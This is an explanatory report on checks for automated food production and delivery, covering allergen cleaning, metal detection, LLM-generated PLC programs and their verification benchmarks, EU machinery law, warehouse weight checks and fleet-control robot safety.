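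Codex Alimentarius notes that companies rarely monitor continuously whether the correct labels are applied. A camera makes continuous monitoring practical on the illustrative line, where a tray passes every three seconds. The check is relatively easy to automate because the software only has to match a barcode, without judging what the food looks like.

### Cleaning between products

Peanut sauce from the previous product can get into a meal that should contain no peanut, and a correct label does not prevent this. Running the peanut-free products first reduces the risk, but scheduling software designed only to save time may choose the opposite order. An interlock can keep the next product from starting until cleaning is finished and a test result is recorded.

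A common rapid test detects ATP, a substance found in living cells, to show whether biological residue remains on a surface. It does not identify allergens such as peanut, and a surface can pass with some allergen still present, so the factory also needs a test for the specific allergen. Either test covers only the spot swabbed, so a robot gripper with joints and seams needs more swabs than a flat steel table.

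A separate US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, also in the eCFR, covers most foods other than meat and poultry. It requires food companies to have controls for allergens and cleaning, but they don't have to validate those controls as they generally must for cooking. The exemption is understandable for labels, since nobody needs a laboratory study to show that a label should list peanuts, but it is less convincing for a new robot gripper. Someone could take the gripper apart after a normal clean and test it for residue before it handles its first peanut-free meal.

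### Metal fragments

The FDA rule also requires adequate measures against metal in food. A useful hazard analysis identifies the source of the metal, such as the Codex Alimentarius example of fragments from blades that break during chopping. This example suggests two checks that provide different evidence, scanning the food with a metal detector and inspecting the blades for missing pieces.

Factories test a metal detector by sending small pieces of known metal through it, usually iron, a non-ferrous metal such as brass, and stainless steel, which is often the hardest to detect. The test should include the reject mechanism, because detecting the metal doesn't help if the tray stays on the belt.

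If a test fails, every tray since the last successful test is suspect. The illustrative line would have to hold up to 1,200 trays with a test every hour, or up to 300 with a test every 15 minutes. The tests take time, but Codex Alimentarius says the frequency should limit how much food a failure affects. The factory should keep the trays on site until the next test passes, because it would have to recall any that had left if the test failed.

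The metal detector also can't find plastic, such as a piece from a gripper. Salty, wet food produces its own signal, so a change of recipe can hide a small metal fragment or cause repeated false alarms. After such a change, the operator has to reset the detector for the new food and repeat the tests with the metal test pieces inside it. If the factory packs meals in aluminium trays, an ordinary metal detector has to check the food before it goes into the tray.

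### What an appliance needs to refuse a recipe

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered the Savey Meal-bot, an AI recipe generator that suggested meals from the ingredients people typed in. Some users experimented by entering household products. The bot proposed an "aromatic water mix" from a list that included bleach and ammonia, and described it as a refreshing drink. Mixing bleach with ammonia releases toxic chloramine gas.

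The company said that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately, which was true, since people who entered bleach were not looking for a meal. The website warned that no human reviewed the recipes and told users to rely on their own judgement. This is a weak safeguard that relies on the reader knowing what bleach is, and nobody reads a recipe that is sent straight to an appliance.

A list of banned ingredients would have stopped this recipe, but if the user typed in turpentine next and the list's author hadn't thought to ban it, that recipe would get through. A list of permitted foods is safer because the appliance rejects anything not on it. It will sometimes reject an unusual spice, but the user can then ask the manufacturer to add it.

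Permitted ingredients can also make a dangerous recipe. Dried red kidney beans contain a natural toxin that boiling destroys but slow cooking at a low temperature may not. An appliance that checks only the ingredients would accept "kidney beans, eight hours at 75 °C". It needs a rule that links the food to the temperature and time, much like a critical limit. It also needs information on whether the beans are dried or canned, since canned beans are already cooked.

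What is in the pot may differ from what is in the recipe. A recipe may list water when the jug contains something else, and a refrigerator camera can mislabel a tub. A barcode is better evidence than a picture, unless someone has refilled the container. An appliance can't verify everything about its contents, so it should ask a person when the answer matters and refuse to proceed if the person doesn't know.

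Datta, Buehler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* that developers of software that designs new foods must build allergen control into the models as a hard constraint, one that no gain in taste or cost can outweigh. They expect people to keep refining the AI's proposals in the near term. When a recipe goes straight to an appliance, the appliance should enforce the constraint too, because the next recipe may come from a different model.

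### Kitchen robots and their makers' claims

Miso Robotics already sells a robot that tends fryers in restaurants, and Chef Robotics sells arms that portion ingredients into trays in food factories. A buyer has to distinguish the checks such a machine performs from its maker's claims about it.

The number of meals a machine has made is a weaker safety claim than it sounds. Someone who falls ill after eating out may never connect the illness with one portion of chicken, so a million meals without a complaint may include faulty ones. The number is evidence of safety only if the machine's maker also reports how it looked for faults and how many it would have found. Hygiene certification for the equipment is useful, but it shows that people can clean the machine and provides little evidence that the food is cooked.

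The buyer of a frying robot should ask whether it measures the food or only the time. If the robot lifts every basket after three minutes and an employee loads twice the usual amount of frozen chicken, the oil cools and the chicken comes out undercooked, but the robot's log looks normal. A temperature sensor in the oil would catch some of these cases, and a probe in the chicken would catch more. The buyer can test this in an afternoon by overfilling a basket on purpose.

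A portioning robot usually doesn't cook anything, so the important questions are whether it can put an ingredient in the wrong tray, whether a scale or camera would detect the mistake, and how staff clean the robot between ingredients that contain different allergens.

### Recognising a hazard and removing it

Makers of general-purpose household robots hope that a large AI model will notice dangers nobody wrote a rule for. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that recognise kitchen hazards also act on them. They put six kinds of hazard, including fire risks, spoilage and tripping hazards, into 30 simulated kitchens and gave eleven models two separate jobs. In the first, the model looked at a scene and reported any hazard. In the second, it chose a robot's next action during a household task and was supposed to remove the hazard before continuing.

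| Model and information | Hazards recognised | Hazards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images and written description | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B, images and written description | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B, images only | 35.1% | 10.3% |

The simulator generated the written descriptions, which were always correct. A real robot would not have such descriptions, so the image-only results are closer to its situation. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, on only 100 examples because of the cost, so the figures for that model are less certain. Newer models may do better.

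A general inability to plan does not seem to explain the gap between the two columns. With the descriptions, Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard. When there was a hazard, most of the wrong actions continued the task. In one of the test's examples, a robot has to wash a butter knife in a sink with a phone in it. An older Qwen model recognised 55.3% of such risks to property but removed none.

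A second agent that only looked for hazards and reported them to the first agent helped in some cases. With the second agent, the older model removed 50.3% of the risks to property, but its success with fire hazards fell from 44.2% to 27.9%. A factory or robot maker would have to test this arrangement on each kind of hazard, because losses like this can't be seen in the average.

The test may be somewhat harsh because it accepted only one specific action for each hazard. A robot that stopped and called a person would presumably have failed, although that is often a sensible response. But the researchers also made the test easier by giving the models the correct history of actions at every step, so earlier mistakes could not build up. They regard the results as a best case.

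Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. That false-alarm rate makes them impractical as a check that must pass before a machine acts. For a known danger such as an unattended burner, a timer that cuts the heat is a better safeguard because it works whether or not the model interrupts its task.

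## Verification in manufacturing

A timer meant as a safeguard in a factory program can cause a failure. Suppose a PLC program commands a gripper to close on a part, waits a fixed time, and then commands a lift to rise. If the gripper takes slightly longer than the fixed time to close, the lift rises without the part, even though the commands were in the right order and the gripper was working within its normal range. Kim and colleagues use this example to introduce PLCWorld, their test of PLC programs written by language models.

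In one of PLCWorld's simplest tasks, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, and a sensor turns on when it is holding the part. A program that waits 0.15 seconds would work on some runs and fail on others. A program that waits a full second would always give the gripper time to close, but it would slow every cycle and still lift an empty gripper if the part was missing. A better program waits for the sensor to turn on and stops with a fault if it hasn't done so after, say, half a second. It also keeps reading the sensor during the lift, because the part can slip.

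### How PLCWorld tests a program

PLCWorld runs each program in a closed-loop simulation, where machines and parts respond to the program's commands. Kim and colleagues wrote 100 tasks, half about moving devices and half about handling parts, using control patterns they found in 2,201 industrial files and documents. Each task runs under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases. Easy tasks involve one basic function, Medium tasks combine several functions of one job, and Hard tasks involve several independent jobs that share equipment.

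The test separately scores whether the plant reached the required state in time and whether the program broke a safety rule, for example by moving a device without its interlock. To check the scoring, Kim and colleagues wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults, and the scoring software detected every fault in at least one condition.

Six language models each wrote a program for every task three times, with no tools and no chance to revise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.96% of the Easy cases, 84.09% of the Medium ones and 24.51% of the Hard ones. Every model's instructions stated that a command does not prove the physical action has finished.

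Sharing equipment between jobs may explain much of the drop, but the Hard tasks were also bigger, averaging 58 signals in the handling tasks and 128 in the motion tasks, compared with eight or nine in the Easy tasks. The results don't show how much of the drop came from sharing equipment and how much from task size.

Nearly all of GPT-5.5's programs passed a preliminary check of their structure and their input and output signals. Of the 1,393 cases that these programs ran, 520 (37.33%) still failed the task or broke a safety rule. In 16 of the 520, the program completed the task but broke a safety rule, so a factory that only counted finished parts would have recorded them as successes.

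The preliminary check did not compile the programs or prove anything about them. The 37.33% therefore shows how little a format check guarantees, but it does not measure how well more rigorous verification works.

### Workflows that check their own programs

Kim and colleagues also tested four workflows that generate a program, check it, and use the results to repair it. All four used GPT-5.5, so the table compares them with a single run of GPT-5.5 on its own.

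| Method | Cases completed | Cases with a broken safety rule | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.1% | 19.2% | 99 s |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 15.6% | 134 s |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 19.4% | 321 s |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 19.1% | 231 s |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 18.0% | 453 s |

The safety column counts only cases in which the program ran, and the times come from separate runs on 18 of the tasks. Given the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks, no workflow completed clearly more or fewer cases than this run of GPT-5.5. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did somewhat worse than the average of three GPT-5.5 runs.

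Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite earlier work in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker together raised the success rate of generated PLC code from 47% to 72%. A *model checker* searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated property. But a program can pass more of these checks without handling parts any better.

The main reason is probably that many proofs never finished. Agents4PLC's model checker, which had two minutes per attempt, ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks. It verified the required properties for only 11 programs, which completed 37 of their 40 cases without breaking a safety rule. Their tasks may have been easier, since a small program is easier both to write and to prove correct.

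Some checks also examined something other than the program's behaviour. LLM4PLC ran its model checker on the language model's description of the plan rather than on the finished program. AutoPLC relied on a compiler. The compiler accepted 94 programs, but about 40% of the cases those programs ran still ended in a failed task or a broken safety rule.

A check can improve a program only if it leads to a repair. On the 18 timed tasks, AutoPLC revised its first program only twice and LLM4PLC five times. None of the workflows could use PLCWorld's simulated plant to find mistakes in its own programs.

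Kim and colleagues had to adapt all four workflows to their test and rebuilt Agents4PLC partly from its published description because the released software was incomplete. The workflows might do better in their original versions or with longer time limits.

### A proof that repeated the program's mistake

Of the 11 programs that Agents4PLC verified, only one failed, and it failed in all three of its cases. Its task was to release a part from a gripper onto a receiver. A signal called X22 turns on when the receiver has the part, but the program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready. It therefore waited for X22 before opening the gripper, but the part could not reach the receiver until the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed closed for the whole simulation.

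Agents4PLC used the task description, without access to the program, to write the properties to be proved. However, the same language model wrote both the program and the properties, and it misinterpreted X22 the same way in each. One property required X22 to be on whenever the gripper opened before the task was complete, and the program met that requirement. Withholding the program from the model when it wrote the properties did not prevent this common-cause failure.

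The proof also did not model the plant. The model checker let each input take any value at any time, so X22 could turn on while the gripper was still holding the part. In contract terms, the program assumed a signal that the receiver guarantees only after the release. Adding that condition to the proof would have exposed the deadlock, but only if someone had also required the gripper to open eventually. An engineer who compared the property with the definition of X22 could have found the mistake in a few minutes.

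The program broke no safety rules because it never opened the gripper, so it could not drop anything. On a real line, a technician might reach in to free the part, so the interlock that holds the arm still would also have to keep the part supported.

### What the simulated plant leaves out

PLCWorld's simulator models positions, timing and which device is holding which part. It does not model contact forces or bending, so a simulated gripper can't crush a thin tray or lose its grip on an oily one. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated machines' responses with measurements from real ones. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions and found them broadly realistic, but the industrial files behind them are confidential, so outsiders can't inspect them.

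The safety score also covers only the rules written for each task, under the conditions chosen for the test. A failure in the simulator is therefore stronger evidence than a success. A program that deadlocks in a simplified plant will very likely deadlock in the real one, if the simulator represents the relevant signals correctly. Programs that succeed in the simulator still have to go through the tests on real equipment.

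### SemaPLC's release gate

The developers of SemaPLC report much better results for it than PLCWorld does. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe a workflow in which the language model can't declare its own program finished. A separate gate releases the program only after three checks:

1. The model reviews the program against the requirements, using a checklist that human developers wrote.
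2. A compiler builds the program together with the existing project.
3. The program runs with test inputs, and the model compares its outputs with the values it expects.

The gate accepts a claimed pass only if it matches the log. Any edit to the program cancels all earlier results, including those for parts the edit did not touch. This takes longer, but it avoids relying on the model to judge what an edit might affect. Each check allows at most two repairs, and if the program still doesn't pass, the gate reports the task as incomplete.

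In one test, a refinery controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. SemaPLC's first program compiled, but it used 2,500 in both cases. The third check simulated a low flow and found the wrong value, which led to a repair.

Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC and three other workflows with seven language models. On 117 small, separate programs, SemaPLC passed an independent formal check 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 63.9% for the best alternative. On 65 programs that had to work inside an existing project, the researchers scored from 0 to 100 how often each program's outputs matched those of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC averaged 52.2, compared with 31.4 for the best alternative.

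They also added the checks one at a time, using one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Checks | Score (0–100) | Text processed per task (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Requirements review | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compiler and test run | 54.1 | 129,000 |

Much of the gain from the compiler came from programs that would otherwise not have run. The test run added another 10.4 points, although it hardly changed the number of programs that compiled. The test run also used the most text, because the model had to load the program, set inputs and read outputs many times.

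Several differences may explain why SemaPLC did not help in PLCWorld. PLCWorld ran the workflows only with GPT-5.5, and with that model SemaPLC had only a small advantage inside existing projects in its developers' own test (65.4 against 63.6 for Agents4PLC). The two tests also used different tasks and measures of success.

Another, more basic reason is probably that SemaPLC's test run sets the inputs by hand, so it can create a situation that the plant never would. If the test turned X22 on, the gripper from the Agents4PLC example would open, and the program would appear to work. In PLCWorld, 89 of SemaPLC's 100 programs passed its own checks, but they failed to complete about 42% of their cases.

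In a separate sample of 32 programs with timers, Tu and colleagues' model checker could neither prove nor disprove any of 174 properties. This weakness matters because the mistake in the gripper program that lifts too early is in its timer. Programs with timers therefore need tests with slow, typical and fast equipment.

The Chinese appliance maker Midea and the robot manufacturer KUKA developed SemaPLC, which KUKA has built into its engineering software. Tu and colleagues say internal project reports show an average 45% reduction in PLC development time. They don't describe a comparison group, and the figure doesn't measure whether the programs became safer.

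### Checking a plan that several robots share

When several robots work together, their combined plan can be unsafe even if each robot's program is correct. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign assembly tasks to robots, then checked the assignments before any robot moved.

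The method translates safety rules from ordinary language into temporal logic. One rule might require a pin to move to the assembly station before a gear does, and another might forbid two robots from placing parts there at the same moment. A plan for several robots rarely fixes the order of every step, because one robot may finish early or late, so the checker searches every order the plan permits. If it finds one that breaks a rule, it sends the steps leading to the violation back to GPT-5, which can try up to five repairs.

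| Robots / parts / rules | Rules met, GPT-5 alone | Rules met, with checking and repair | Average checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50.0% | 92.5% | 0.10 s |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 1.53 s |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50.0% | 86.3% | 25.46 s |

The checker caught the remaining violations, such as the 7.5% in the smallest scenario, but Lim and colleagues report that GPT-5 failed to turn the feedback into a correct plan. A gate that blocks every plan with a known violation would keep the robots still in these cases, which would reduce production.

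Each extra robot multiplied the checking time by about 16, so a fifth robot might raise it to around seven minutes if the pattern continued. That delay is acceptable when a factory prepares a new product overnight, but not when a robot breaks down and the others are waiting for a new plan. Lim and colleagues suggest dividing larger factories into subsystems and checking each separately, although someone then has to check the handoffs between subsystems.

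The method relies on an expert to confirm that each formal rule means the same as the original sentence. It also assumes that the system can observe the events in the rules, so a false report that a robot has placed the pin would let the plan continue without the pin in place.

### The inspection camera and its reject gate

Factories often use a camera to inspect each product and a mechanical pusher to remove the bad ones. The camera is the producer and the pusher is the receiver. A correct judgement from the camera is of little use if the pusher removes the wrong item.

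Suppose a camera on the ready-meal line inspects the seal on each tray after packing (all figures for this line are illustrative). The trays are 0.6 m apart on a belt moving at 0.2 m/s, and the pusher is 1.8 m past the camera, so a bad tray reaches it after nine seconds. If the program waits nine seconds but the belt pauses for three of them, the pusher removes the good tray in front and the bad one continues, which is the same error as in the gripper example. The program should measure how far the belt has moved and have a sensor confirm the tray's number at the pusher.

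A tray should continue only if the camera signals a pass. If the rule is instead to push a tray off the belt when the camera reports a fault, a camera that has lost power lets every tray through. Under the first rule, the same failure sends every tray into the reject bin. A bin with room for 20 trays then fills in a minute, and the belt should stop when it is full.

The line also needs evidence that each rejected tray has left it. One sensor in the chute to the bin can detect the tray falling, and another just past the pusher can confirm that the tray's place on the belt is empty. If the first sensor detects no tray or the second detects one, the belt stops. Suppose the second sensor is 0.6 m past the pusher and the warehouse robot picks up trays 1.2 m past that sensor. The belt then has six seconds to stop before the robot can take the bad tray.

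Confirmation is most useful against faults that persist. If 12 trays an hour have bad seals and the camera catches 95% of them, a jammed pusher would let through about 11 detected bad trays an hour. With the sensors, the first such tray stops the line. A lock on the bin prevents anyone who thinks a rejected tray looks fine from putting it back on the belt.

As with the metal detector, known-bad test pieces should check the whole sequence, here from the camera to the bin. They should travel at full production speed, and they need some variety:

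- There should be a test piece for each kind of defect, with the defect close to the smallest size that the camera has to find. A tray with no film at all proves very little about small leaks.
- Two bad trays in a row test whether the pusher can return in time for the second.
- A good tray directly behind a bad one tests whether the pusher removes only the bad one.

Test pieces also wear out. A small tear in a seal can grow with handling until even a deteriorating camera would find it, so the test can miss a decline in the camera's performance. If the camera uses a learned model, the developers should keep images of the test pieces out of its training data, or the model may learn to recognise those particular trays.

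If the camera misses a test piece or the pusher fails to remove it, the line should stop, and the factory should hold the suspect trays as it would after a failed metal detector test. A successful test doesn't establish the catch rate, because a camera that catches all five test pieces could still miss up to 45% of such defects, at 95% confidence.

In one of PLCWorld's Hard tasks, a program coordinates assembly, inspection and repair on a single turntable. The program must inspect each repaired product again before releasing it. As with SemaPLC's edits, changing the item makes the earlier result out of date.

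### Who answers for machines combined into one system

On the ready-meal line, the makers of the packing robot and the warehouse robot may each have built a safe machine without considering the transfer table that both robots reach. If someone presses the emergency stop on the packing robot, the warehouse robot may keep moving unless whoever connected them made the button stop both.

ISO 11161 is the international safety standard for two or more machines that work together as a manufacturing system. The standards catalogue Genorma describes its scope as the safety of the connection between the machines, which leaves each machine to its own standard. The 2007 edition was still current in June 2026, when ISO's *Safety of machinery* listed its replacement, a third edition, as being in the final approval phase.

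ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, makes a similar division. Its first part covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and its second covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. ISO published new editions of both parts in 2025. The division makes sense because the same arm poses quite different dangers holding a sponge and holding a knife.

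Standards describe good practice, but in the European Union machinery law determines who is legally responsible. The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under both laws, a group of machines arranged and controlled to work as one counts as a single machine. Whoever combines them takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole system, including assessing its risks, preparing technical documentation and declaring that it meets the law. A factory can hire a specialist company to combine the four machines, but if its own engineers do it, the factory is normally the manufacturer of the combined system.

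Under the new regulation, anyone who makes a *substantial modification* also becomes the manufacturer of the part they changed, or of the whole system if the change affects all of it. A substantial modification is, roughly, a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require significant new protection. A software update that made the packing robot move faster near people could qualify. A new vision model that only selects cook programs probably would not, because food law covers the risk of undercooked chicken.

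### Learned safety components and the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before they go on sale, so manufacturers can't certify these components themselves. The same rule applies to learned safety systems built into machines. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* points out that software can count as a safety component, so a person detector sold as a program could fall under the rule.

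The rule's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a detector that was trained on images before sale and has not changed since. The detector may fall outside the rule because it no longer evolves, or within it because the rule was meant to cover learned behaviour. A manufacturer should ask an assessment body early which reading applies, because a late answer could delay the whole line.

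A PLC program written by a language model is ordinary code that does not change itself, even though the model learned from examples. If the program performs a safety function, the usual requirements for safety software apply, and the machine's supplier can't pass responsibility to the language model.

The regulation also requires that machines with self-evolving control systems stay within their defined task and space, and that people can correct them at any time. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

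The EU's AI Act would originally have applied to many of these systems as well. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*). According to the text of the new law (Council of the EU, 2026), AI systems under Section B are, for most purposes, not directly subject to the AI Act, and the laws for each sector will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

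Manufacturers should therefore need one assessment instead of two. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation itself requires independent assessment of self-evolving safety components, so leaving the AI Act's direct scope does not remove that requirement.

The drawback is that the detailed AI requirements and their standards may arrive after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the changes were finally adopted, advised manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards in the meantime and to consider the state of science and technology. It also said they could rely for now on standards developed for the AI Act.

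A factory ordering a production line for 2027 should specify in the purchase contract who will be the manufacturer of the combined system, who will arrange any independent assessment, and who must approve later software updates. Otherwise each supplier may reasonably assume that someone else is responsible for the transfer table.

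## Verification in warehouses and delivery

After the transfer table on the illustrative line, the warehouse robot takes the sealed trays of meals to a cold store. Suppose the factory also sells directly to customers. A picking robot later collects the trays for each order and puts them in a delivery box. The warehouse robot carries stacks of boxes to a van, and a driver delivers them. If each order has 12 trays, the line's 1,200 trays an hour fill 100 boxes.

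| Handoff (illustrative line) | Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold store to picking robot | Barcode | A tray of the wrong meal | The right label on the wrong food |
| Picking robot to box | Camera image | A crushed tray | A crushed tray underneath another |
| Filled box to sealing | Weight | A missing tray | A swap for a meal of similar weight |
| Boxes to warehouse robot | Load stability | A leaning stack | A stack that tips only in an emergency stop |
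| Warehouse robot to van | Temperature record | A cold store that warmed overnight | A warm corner far from the sensor |
| Van to customer | Proof of delivery | A box left at the wrong address | A box that arrived warm |

### What a weight check can detect

Suppose tray weights have a standard deviation of 4 g (all figures for this line are illustrative). Some trays are heavier than average and some lighter, so the differences partly cancel. The total weight of 12 trays has a standard deviation of 4 × √12, or about 14 g.

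An alarm set at three standard deviations, about 42 g, will stop a correct order only about once every four hours. It will catch any box missing a tray, because a tray weighs about 400 g.

A swap is harder to catch. If the picking robot packs a meal that is 30 g heavier than the right one, the alarm sounds only when the other variations happen to add another 12 g. That happens about 19% of the time, so four out of five such swaps get through. A tighter limit catches more of them but also stops more correct orders:

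| Alarm limit | 30 g swaps caught | Correct orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 42 g | 19% | 0.2% |
| 28 g | 56% | 4% |
| 12 g | 90% | 39% |

Weighing the box after each tray goes in works much better, because the scale then has to detect a 30 g difference in one tray instead of in twelve. Even if the scale adds an error of 2 g (one standard deviation) to every reading, an alarm at three standard deviations, now about 15 g, catches more than 99.9% of these swaps. Twelve weighings per box cause more false alarms, affecting about 3% of orders, but the robot can resolve many of them by weighing the tray again.

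The 14 g figure holds only if the trays vary independently. If the filling machine overfills every tray by 4 g, the total for 12 trays is 48 g too high, and the 42 g alarm stops about two-thirds of the correct orders. If the machine underfills every tray by 2.5 g, a swap for a meal that is 30 g too heavy brings the total back to within 3 g of the expected weight. The factory should therefore keep updating the expected weight, using trays it has identified by something other than weight.

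### What a barcode adds, and what defeats both checks

A barcode scan identifies the meal, so it catches a swap even if the two meals weigh the same. The weight check catches some scanning mistakes. If the robot scans one tray twice and leaves another out, the scanner counts 12 trays but the box is 400 g too light.

Some errors get past both:

- A labelling error during a product changeover can put a plain chicken label on a tray of chicken in peanut sauce. The barcode matches the order, and the two meals may weigh the same.
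- The robot may scan a tray, drop it, and pick up the one beside it.
- An ordinary product barcode is the same on every tray of that meal, so an out-of-date tray passes. The code has to include the tray number or the date.
- Two correctly packed boxes may get each other's address labels after the checks. Each customer then receives a perfectly good order that belongs to someone else, which is dangerous if one of them has an allergy.
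- If the product database links a barcode to the wrong recipe, every scan of that barcode confirms the error.

Scanning each tray as it enters the box, instead of when the robot picks it up, removes most of the risk from a dropped tray. A final scan that compares the address label with a tray number inside the box would catch swapped labels, but only if it happens after labelling and while the box is still within reach. The line has to detect the peanut sauce earlier, at the labeller.

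### Stability, temperature and proof of delivery

A load that is stable in normal driving may tip when the robot stops suddenly. A stack starts to tip when the robot brakes harder than g × b/(2h), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, b is the depth of the stack's base in the direction of travel, and h is the height of its centre of gravity. For a base of 0.4 m and a centre of gravity at 0.8 m, the limit is about 2.5 m/s², so the stack stays stable under the robot's normal braking of 1.5 m/s². An emergency stop at 3 m/s² would halve the stopping distance, which is better for a person in the way, but the stack would start to tip towards them. Engineers therefore have to test stability at the robot's hardest braking or limit the height of the stack.

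An average temperature can hide a warm period. If a van's cargo space spends seven hours at 3 °C and one hour at 11 °C, its average is 4 °C. The gate at the end of the journey should check the longest warm period and reject any record with gaps, since a sensor that lost power during the warm hour would otherwise produce a better record than one that kept working. The sensor's position also matters, because air beside the cooling unit can be several degrees colder than a box by the door.

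Proof of delivery is usually a photograph, a location, a signature or a code that the customer reads out. A photograph shows that a box was on a doorstep, but satellite positioning may not distinguish that doorstep from the one next door. A code is stronger evidence that the right person has the box. None of these shows that chilled food was still cold, so the record also needs a temperature reading taken at delivery. If the driver leaves the box outside, the record should include the maximum time the packaging can keep the food cold.

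### Why robots need both a planner and their own brakes

In a warehouse with many mobile robots, a central planner called *fleet control* usually reserves their routes, while each robot detects obstacles and stops by itself. Suppose each robot travels at 1.5 m/s, needs 0.9 m to stop, and can detect objects 1.5 m ahead. It can stop in time for a pallet or a person standing still. But two of these robots heading towards each other need a combined 1.8 m to stop, so they collide. Fleet control prevents this by never reserving the same stretch of aisle for both. It can't protect a person who steps into the aisle, because it has no data on that person's location.

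VDA 5050 is a common language for fleet control and mobile robots from different makers. The German car industry association VDA develops it with the engineering association VDMA, and the institute IFL leads the technical work. IFL's *What is the VDA 5050?* lists version 3.0.0 as the current release. The specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), divides a route into a *base*, which fleet control has released for the robot to drive, and a *horizon*, which is planned but not yet released. The robot must stop at the end of the base unless fleet control has extended it.

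Fleet control can't change a base after sending it. It can send a cancellation, but wireless messages get lost, so VDA considers cancellation unreliable and has fleet control treat the base as already driven. If the connection drops, the robot continues to the end of its base. With a 30 m base at 1.5 m/s, it could drive for 20 seconds without fleet control being able to stop it. A shorter base reduces the risk, but the robot will brake unnecessarily whenever an extension arrives late.

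The interface deals with several of the message faults listed earlier for the oven. Every update to an order has a number, so the robot can reject an old one or ignore a duplicate. An update must also begin where the released route ended, so the robot can detect a missing update. The robot rejects orders that are malformed, refer to a map it doesn't have, or require something it can't do, such as lifting a load higher than its forks reach. These checks do not establish that an order is sensible, so an order to take the wrong pallet to a van can pass all of them.

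Version 3.0 also covers robots that plan their own paths. Fleet control can now define zones with rules, such as a restricted area or one that a robot may enter only with permission (VDA, 2026). If fleet control withdraws permission, it must treat the permission as still valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal. Without this rule, a second robot could enter while the first was still inside and had not received the message.

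When a person takes manual control of a robot, the robot deletes its zone requests, even if it is standing in one of the requested zones. A fleet control program that checked only the list of requests would then treat that zone as empty. VDA notes that fleet control can keep tracking the robot's position and decide whether other robots may enter.

### The duties that stay on the vehicle

VDA states that its specification is not a safety standard and does not allocate responsibility for safety among operators, system integrators, vehicle makers and fleet control suppliers. The specification also omits security measures. IFL adds that the robots must still meet local safety standards.

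The main international standard is ISO 3691-4, which covers the safety of driverless industrial trucks and how to verify it (ISO, 2023). According to a summary by the US standards body ANSI, its braking requirements apply to the truck itself. The brakes must work when the power supply fails and come on automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering. They must also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people.

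| Duty | Fleet control | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Releases it one stretch at a time | Stops at the end of the released stretch |
| Position | Follows the vehicle's reports | Works out where it is |
| Orders | Numbers every update | Rejects old, malformed and impossible ones |
| Person in the way | No safety duty under VDA 5050 | Detects the person and stops in time |
| Loss of power or steering | No safety duty under VDA 5050 | Brakes automatically |

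Even with a perfect network, fleet control would be poorly suited to take over the last two duties. A robot must report its state at least every 30 seconds, and sooner if something relevant happens, such as passing a waypoint. Between waypoints, its reports may show only which stretch of the route it is on.

The stopping distance has to be tested with the heaviest load and the worst floor the maker allows. If a wet floor halves the warehouse robot's deceleration to 0.75 m/s², its braking distance from 1.5 m/s doubles from 0.75 m to 1.5 m. A robot that passed its test empty on dry concrete may then hit a person even though it detected them correctly.

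A release zone would suit the transfer table, since only one robot should reach over it at a time. But the VDA interface covers only messages between fleet control and mobile robots, so it doesn't cover the packing robot, which is fixed to the floor. The factory would need a separate link for the packing robot, and an interlock that keeps its arm away from the table while the zone is in use.

### The fire at Erith

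On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and a fire started. The robots move over the top of a storage grid to collect groceries. Bateman's *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* reports that about 800 staff left the building before the fire brigade arrived. The brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, and nobody was hurt.

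Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) said that the sprinklers had worked and that less than 1% of the grid was damaged. The site was operating again two days later. Ocado's 1% figure does not measure the effect on customers. The site handled around 150,000 orders a week, and The Grocer reported that thousands were cancelled or sent to other warehouses.

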